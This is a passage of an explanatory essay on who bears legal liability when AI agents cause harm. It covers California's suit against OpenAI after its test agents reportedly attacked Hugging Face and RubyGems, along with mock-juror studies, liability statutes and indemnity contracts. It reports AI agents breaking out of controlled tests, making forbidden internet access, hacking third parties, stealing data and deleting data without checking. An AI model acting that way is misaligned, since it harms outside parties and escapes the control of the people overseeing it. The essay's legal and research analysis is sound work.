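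Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charging anyone for these hacks under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees about the third case, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know what its agents could do. In Kajunju's view, the conduct is "knowing" by the second or third incident.

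On the public evidence, the attack on Hugging Face falls somewhere between the first case and the third. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, but the July alerts before the attack concerned OpenAI's own systems. Its agents also attacked RubyGems, a repository of software code, in May, but this came to light only after July, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew when the tests resumed. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that let a similar attack happen now.

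Knowledge was just as hard to prove in the military cases. Command responsibility would not help here, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime.

LASST tried to get around the problem by suing under California's own computer-access law. Its suit alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects is true. Resuming the tests on 7 July is the best evidence for it, but someone who wrongly thought a partial fix was good enough would be careless, not wilfully blind. California law also bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own, but that does not prove that a human knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely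 without merit".

New legislation could remove the need to prove intent. Senator Hawley summed up his view at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". On 1 October, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so Ohm's proposal would cover it only if a court treated the platform as critical infrastructure.

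Anthropic has also warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Such a warning helps to protect a company from shareholders who later say it hid the risk. It doesn't help victims of a break-in, except by making it hard for the company to claim afterwards that nobody foresaw the danger.

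### What California is asking for

California's suit claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards. Neither claim is made under hacking law, and neither requires the state to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The state can rely on the alerts and on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control.

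The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 unnamed parties. Lopez observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but the state has not named an executive. Florida did name Altman personally when it sued OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That suit came before the attack and concerned the safety of ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that Altman is being blamed for the attack.

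Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The size of the penalty would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation:

- **Each loss of control:** 80 incidents would cost $200,000.
- **Each agent in the attack:** 700 agents would cost $1.75 million.
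- **Each person misled:** one million people would cost $2.5 billion.

The first two sums would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size. The third would be a serious sanction, but it depends on proving that OpenAI deceived the public, not just that it ran a dangerous test.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

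OpenAI also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This objection is partly fair, since Anthropic's models stole data too and no state is known to have sued Anthropic over it. But Anthropic's three incidents involved basic techniques and no sign of cheating, and Anthropic found them in its own review. OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of agents and came after several alerts, so a state with limited resources had good reason to start with OpenAI.

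Less than five months passed between OpenAI's announcement and 5 December, too short a time to conclude that no penalty will come. Cruise lost its driverless permits within weeks of its crash, but OpenAI is not known to have needed a permit for its tests, so California has to win in court or reach a settlement before it can impose a penalty.

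## Where jurors and liability law put the fault when an AI cannot bear it

A court cannot order an AI agent to pay damages, because the law does not treat it as a person. In a suit over an accident, American jurors usually divide the fault among people and companies in percentages, which the judge uses to decide who pays. If jurors think the AI itself was at fault, they have to assign its share to someone else, and experiments suggest that some of it goes to the user or even the victim.

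### An experiment with mock jurors

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), researchers at two American universities reported an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, producing 398 records. One story closely resembles the hospital example. A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and asks it to fix a slow website, without mentioning that a neighbour's electronics store uses the same server. The agent finds the server full and deletes all ordering data older than a week. Most of it belongs to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

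In every story the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the deployer, which had also developed the AI. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault. Participants then divided the fault among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

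About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Participants blamed it in 37 percent of the records about the deleted data, but in fewer than 10 percent of those about a weight-loss plan, where the harmful advice came from the user. One participant put 65 percent of the fault on the AI for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

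### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 percent

The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for blame that people first place on an AI and then pass to the user or victim, not the deployer. They found it in 27 to 73 percent of the records that had blamed the AI. The range is wide because they measured leakage in two ways, which three participants' answers illustrate. All three had judged a story about a leaked manuscript and had given the victim 10 percent of the fault, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. They then reassigned the AI's 15 percent differently:

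| New division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

By the stricter measure, the deployer should take all of the AI's share, so both the proportional division and the last one count as leakage. Such leakage occurred in 71 of 97 records, or 73 percent. The blame leaked only to the user in 31 records, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the more lenient measure, only the last division counts, because the participant became harsher on the victim and user relative to the deployer. That happened in 26 of 95 records, or 27 percent.

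Each measure has support in American law. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a court that treated an AI like an employee would add the AI's share of the fault to the deployer's. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court counted all 64 percent against the employer. But when a party cannot pay, courts often divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault. A California court once raised shares of 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent for this reason.

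The 27 percent figure is better evidence of a bias against users and victims than the larger figure, which includes people who only scaled up their first answer. Even 27 percent may be too high, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, and some participants may just have changed their minds. Participants also began by assigning a share to the AI, which real jurors never get to do, so real jurors might divide the fault differently.

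### What the leak costs in dollars

Suppose the three participants' divisions of fault were verdicts in a case with a $100,000 loss, and the user has no money. In most states, the judge first deducts the victim's share. Under proportionate liability, each defendant then pays only its share, as when Tesla owed a third of the compensation in the Benavides case. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all of the remaining compensation from any defendant who was at fault.

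| Division (victim/deployer/user) | Victim collects under proportionate liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10/55/35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12/47/41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25/30/45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Leakage costs this victim up to $25,000 under proportionate liability and up to $15,000 under joint and several liability, which makes the deployer cover what the user can't pay. The victim still bears the loss from any blame that leaks to them.

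Shifting fault to the victim can cost the victim much more in states that deny compensation above a set share of fault. Under one common rule, a victim with 49 percent of the fault can recover $51,000 of a $100,000 loss, but a victim with 50 percent recovers nothing. A few places still deny compensation to any victim who was even 1 percent at fault.

The researchers propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties negligently deployed or used generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception to their usual liability rules for spills of hazardous substances. The rule can seem unfair to a defendant who was barely involved. If damages are $100,000 and a company bears 1 percent of the fault, the victim 1 percent, and a user who cannot pay the other 98, the company owes $99,000. The researchers also acknowledge that the rule could slow down small developers.

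Jurors might also invent fault to make a rich company pay. The third phase tested this, and the effect was small. When a rule had a cut-off, participants moved across it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 where they saw no such rule. None of those who crossed it mentioned the money. One participant kept the same reasons for blaming the victim but lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to allow compensation. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent, the point at which it could owe the full compensation, by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe.

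This result is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. They did not tell participants which party could pay, because courts usually exclude such evidence. But a real juror could guess without it that a large AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

### Adding a developer to the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people assign blame when a developer is also involved. British and American participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. In some versions, the user asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose the crime. In others, he ordered the hack. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less.

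| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose to hack; developer had skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| User ordered the hack; developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |

When the AI had chosen the crime, mentioning a negligent developer lowered the user's blame by about 13 points, a drop that only just reached statistical significance. The change in blame for the AI was not statistically significant. The user's blame fell even though the new version also said that he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which might have been expected to raise it. When the user had ordered the hack, the developer's negligence did not reduce his blame.

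These results suggest that a user's lawyer should tell the jury what the developer failed to do, at least if the user's request was innocent. In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and blame for the user who had made the vague request fell to 28. A company that describes its product as several components could therefore unintentionally reduce the blame placed on the user.

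Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the vague instruction and a man decided to hack the bank. People blamed him more than they blamed the AI that made the same decision in the original version, with ratings of 94 and 74.

### Where the experiments disagree

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever one had broken a norm, and the extra blame did not depend on whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more went with blaming the other less.

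In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a larger study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, almost 5,000 people judged crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people showed a bias against humans, blaming the driver more than the car. This pattern fits many real cases better than simpler accounts of blame do, including the Tempe crash, in which both Uber's software and its operator failed.

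Other results point the opposite way. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. It also describes another in which people judged the automated crash more harshly. The earlier experiment on human members of AI-human teams also found that responsibility shifted onto the human, but Carro and Lagnado's participants put most of the blame for an unrequested crime on the AI.

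Some of this conflict probably comes from the stories used in the experiments. If an AI commits a crime that nobody asked for, readers blame the AI and see the user as innocent. If the user was supposed to catch the AI's mistake, both have failed, and the user looks careless. The second kind of accident is more common at work, so experiments with innocent users may underestimate how much blame users would face there.

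Researchers also disagree about whether people blame an AI because they see it as having a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and its company less. In the mock-juror experiment, seeing AI systems as able to plan or feel was almost unrelated to how much fault participants gave the AI. Both findings could hold, because the mock jurors rated the AI systems they use in daily life, not the ones in the stories. If seeing a mind in an AI does shift blame onto it, a company could reduce its own blame by describing its agent as an independent being. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with the word "misaligned".

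### Commanders and operators of military AI

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI able to make its own decisions.

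Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still gave it an average rating above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, and the average responsibility of the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions. In the United States and Germany, people clearly held the general responsible only when the pilot was an AI.

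Participants in this experiment therefore shifted blame up the chain of command, whereas the mock jurors often shifted it to users and victims. This may be because the general was the only human in the AI version. The Cruise crash was similar, because there was nobody below the company to share the blame. If the story had included an operator supervising the AI pilot, participants might have put some of the general's blame on that person. Kneer and Christen did not ask about the operator or the aircraft's manufacturer.

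*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments about drone mistakes that killed civilians. Americans blamed the operator less as the drone became more autonomous. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises similar research on civilian vehicles, where automation may shift perceived responsibility towards manufacturers and the organisations that run the vehicles. These findings are a reason to expect fewer moral crumple zones as systems become more autonomous, provided that the public knows how little the operator could do. The Patriot and McCain crews might not have benefited, because investigators took months to establish how the equipment had misled the crews.

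The wording of a news report can also affect blame. In a University of Essex study, people blamed a military robot more for civilian deaths in the same incident when the description made it sound more advanced (*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths*, 2024).

These attitudes do not predict whom a military will punish. The American public might well hold a general responsible for an AI pilot, but the general's superiors would decide the punishment, and in most of the cases described earlier, superiors imposed little or none.

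### From short stories to verdicts

These experiments resemble a civil jury's work more than a military investigator's, but large differences remain. A participant reads one paragraph in which the researchers state what each party did. In a trial, the parties argue over those facts, and the developer may hold most of the records. Jurors also hear witnesses and must discuss the case with one another, and discussion could correct an odd individual judgement or spread it. All the mock jurors had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of a typical jury.

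The researchers also wrote their stories to produce particular divisions of fault. In the deleted-data story, they meant about half the fault to fall on the victim, and participants gave him 41 percent on average. That figure reflects the ignored emails and the shared password, so it doesn't show how much blame victims of AI agents usually get.

Real jurors may be harder on companies than online survey participants are. The mock-juror paper cites earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, although they were also suspicious of injured people. The punitive damages in the Benavides case are consistent with that higher standard. Many cases also never reach a jury. Such experiments are therefore better at showing what can shift blame than at predicting verdicts.

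### Closing off the AI as a defence

California has written the second phase of the experiment into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that somebody else was at fault.

In the deleted-data story, the deployer could not tell a California jury that its agent had acted on its own. It could still say that the restaurant owner gave the agent a password without explaining what was on the server, and that the neighbour ignored advice to make backups. The law therefore stops the deployer from shifting blame to the AI, but not to the user or victim.

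Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies only to discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as one about a job, so it would not cover a case where an AI deleted a database.

Lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island have proposed putting more of the liability on developers. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI themselves. A developer would then be liable even if it had taken reasonable precautions, so the neighbour in the story would not have to prove negligence, which is the hardest part of the case.

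### The European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive goes further than any of the American laws described here. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product causes harm, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of them.

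The directive also makes it easier to prove a case about a complex system. Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show how an AI caused the harm, the court must presume that it did, and the company must rebut this with evidence such as its logs. This account slightly simplifies the rule, because the victim must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The rule would still help in a case like White's against Raytheon, where the company held most of the knowledge of how the system worked.

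Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if its owner did not use it for professional purposes. The electronics store would therefore get nothing and would have to rely on its country's ordinary negligence law. Strict liability also requires a defect, and if an agent deletes data that its user actually told it to delete, the product may have worked as it should.

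### What counts as reasonable care

Where strict liability does not apply, a victim normally has to prove negligence. Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, uses a formula from American case law under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the hospital could have made its agent ask for a second approval before any mass deletion, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Without this safeguard, there is a 1 percent chance each year of losing $5 million. That is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, more than the safeguard would cost, so leaving it out was negligent. The clerk was not careless for failing to check all 40,000 supposed duplicates, since at one minute each that would have taken about 667 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. But the clerk may have been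 careless not to read the agent's plan.

Htin argues that laws requiring human oversight often ignore this difference by assuming that a person can catch the AI's errors, even when a company bought the system because it detects things people can't. The overseer then becomes a "liability sponge", much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Htin would require deployers to give overseers a workable role and training for failures. He would also presume developers negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they followed a recognised safety standard.

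Such a standard would give developers a clear target, but they might meet it only on paper, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Texas already protects developers who follow a recognised framework from liability under its AI act, but not from every claim an injured person might bring.

### How contracts move the cost

A verdict settles what each defendant owes the victim, but the companies may have agreed beforehand on who finally bears the cost. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to reimburse another for certain losses or claims. CACI sought similar reimbursement from the US government over Abu Ghraib.

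Suppose patients win $1 million over the hospital's lost records. The jury puts 40 percent of the fault on the AI company, 35 percent on the software company and 25 percent on the hospital. The software company had promised to indemnify the AI company for claims arising from its product, and the hospital had made the same promise to the software company.

1. The AI company pays the patients $400,000 and recovers it from the software company.
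2. The software company has now paid that sum plus its own $350,000, and recovers all $750,000 from the hospital.
3. The hospital, which has also paid its own $250,000, bears the full $1 million.

The jury's division of fault did not affect the result. California's AB 316 would not change this, because it limits a defendant's arguments against the victim but does not restrict contracts between companies. The European directive bars companies from using contracts to exclude liability to an injured person, but largely leaves them free to share the cost among themselves.

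The mock-juror researchers leave the division of liability between developer and deployer to contract law because both are usually companies that can negotiate. A large software company can, but a small hospital may have to accept standard terms. Contracts can also move costs onto the developer. Some large AI vendors promise to indemnify business customers against copyright claims, presumably because customers would otherwise be afraid to buy.

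The clerk is unlikely to pay in either case, because an employer normally covers its employees' negligence. Blame that shifts to an employee therefore becomes mainly the employer's expense, though the employee may still lose the job. In the experiments, by contrast, the user was a private person who could be sued alone. An indemnity protects a company only if whoever gave it can pay. If the $1 million judgment bankrupted the hospital, the software company could be left with most of the $750,000, even though the jury had found it 35 percent at fault.
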